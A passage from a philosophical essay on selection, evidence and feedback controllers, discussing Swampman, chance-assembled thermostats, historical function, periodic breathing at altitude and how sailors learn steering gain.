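Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, argues that the two sides are trying to explain different things. Those who think selection explains individual traits want to explain the whole fact that an organism has a trait, while their opponents, including Sober, want to explain one particular contrast. Cheng considers both aims reasonable, but thinks Sober's side is wrong if it claims that selection *never* explains the contrast, and gives symbiosis, the transfer of genes between organisms, and selection at the level of genes as exceptions.

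Gene transfer is an exception even by Sober's test. A bacterium can acquire a gene for antibiotic resistance from a neighbour during its life. If antibiotics had not made the gene common among its neighbours, the same bacterium might never have acquired it.

The comparison with an engineer is limited, though, because in most animals selection affects which individuals are born rather than altering those that already exist. An electrician who wires a thermostat wrongly makes that thermostat fail, so the electrician's knowledge directly affects the individual device. Selection shaped the structure of a mammal's temperature control less directly, through the survival of ancestors that passed it on.

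### A controller that comes together by chance

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turned a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman would behave just as Davidson would have, but Davidson argued that it would have no thoughts and mean nothing by its words, because it had never learned those words by dealing with the things they refer to.

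If lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble a thermostat connected to a boiler, it would heat a room exactly as well as a manufactured one with the same structure, as the screening-off equation predicts. This thermostat would work even though no one had used evidence to produce it, so the evidence argument can't apply to every possible controller.

The argument can still apply to nearly all real controllers, because accidents of this kind are so unlikely. How unlikely depends on how complex the controller is. If only the sign of its gain has to be right, a random controller works half the time. If 20 independent parts each have two equally likely forms, and only one form of each part works, the chance that all 20 are right is 1 in 1,048,576. A working controller is therefore weak evidence that anything favoured working controllers if it is simple, but very strong evidence if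 it is complex.

Mutation produces a real but limited version of this case. The first animal with an improved gain owes the improvement to a copying error, although selection shaped the rest of its controller. The improvement works as well in that animal as in its descendants.

Some philosophers define a part's function by its history. Ruth Millikan, for example, holds that a heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helped ancestral hearts to be reproduced. On her account, Swampman's heart pumps blood but has no function. If "success" meant performing a function in this sense, the thermostat from the scrapyard could not succeed, however warm it kept the room. History would then matter by definition and the screening-off equation would fail, but we would learn nothing new about what keeps the room warm.

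### An evolved controller in a new environment

Feedback controls human breathing. Sensors in the brainstem and near the arteries of the neck respond to carbon dioxide and oxygen in the blood, and nerves adjust breathing accordingly. At sea level, this usually keeps breathing steady during sleep.

At high altitude, the lack of oxygen makes breathing respond more strongly to changes in carbon dioxide, which amounts to a higher gain. Blood also takes several seconds to travel from the lungs to the sensors. This combination often makes breathing oscillate, as happens with a heating controller that has a high gain and a slow sensor. A sleeping climber breathes deeply until there is too little carbon dioxide in the blood, stops breathing for several seconds while the carbon dioxide builds up, then breathes deeply again.

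A physiologist who knew the gain, the delay and the amount of oxygen in the air could predict these pauses without knowing anything about human evolution. Someone who knew only that most human ancestors lived at low altitude could not predict the pauses, but would have good reason to expect the controller to work at sea level and less reason to expect it to work near the top of a mountain.

In 1983 Sukhamay Lahiri and colleagues reported that high-altitude Sherpas, whose breathing responded less strongly to a lack of oxygen, did not have the sustained pauses in breathing that visiting lowlanders had. This fits the idea that a controller works best in the conditions where its lineage has lived. But long residence at high altitude can also weaken the response, so the finding does not prove that selection made the difference.

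The case shows why the screening-off equation has to hold the surroundings fixed. With the surroundings written in, it becomes

P(success | structure, surroundings, history) = P(success | structure, surroundings)

If we know a controller's structure but not its surroundings, its history can still improve our predictions. Suppose an investigator finds that a controller has a positive gain but can't tell whether its output warms or cools the animal, and considers both equally likely. From the structure alone, the chance that it works is 50%. If she learns that the animal's ancestors have been under strong selection for temperature control in the place where it now lives, she can be almost certain that it works. If she then learns that someone has moved the animal to a place where the output is as likely to cool as to warm it, the chance returns to 50%. Once she has measured what the output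 does, the history no longer improves her prediction.

### Whether reliable success needs evidence

A thermostat succeeds reliably without having beliefs or drawing inferences. Ordinary thermostats and evolved controllers are still compatible with the more cautious view that reliable success requires evidence to have been used at some point, either in the system or in the process that produced it. A thermostat assembled by chance in a scrapyard is a counterexample to this view, because it could work for years even though nothing had used evidence to produce it.

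So a controller does not strictly need to use evidence to succeed reliably. The evidence argument gives us reason to expect that complex controllers that match their surroundings will be extremely rare unless some process favours controllers that work. That is enough to explain why the complex controllers we find usually work.

The claim has content only if "using evidence" requires a process to respond to evidence of what works, rather than just happen to produce a match. Selection does this when it removes bad variants, and an engineer does it by testing prototypes, but lightning does not.

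Even with this restriction, the claim doesn't cover everything that stays stable. Like the bath with the tap running, a star resists disturbance without being a controller. If fusion in its core slows, the core contracts and heats up, which speeds up fusion again. This happens without a designer or selection among stars, so stability alone is not evidence of either.

The evidence also doesn't have to come from an animal's ancestors. People learning to sail often move the tiller too little, so the boat stays off course, or too much, so it swings past the right direction. With practice, they learn how strongly to respond. Small boats make this easier because they react quickly. An experienced sailor may hold a course without thinking, using a gain she learned from her own experience. Selection gave her the ability to learn it, even if her ancestors never saw a boat.

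While conditions stay the same, an inherited controller with a suitable gain can work as well as a learned one. The two differ when conditions change. If the sailor moves to a heavier boat, she may steer badly at first, but she can adjust within a few minutes, which an animal with a fixed inherited gain could not do.
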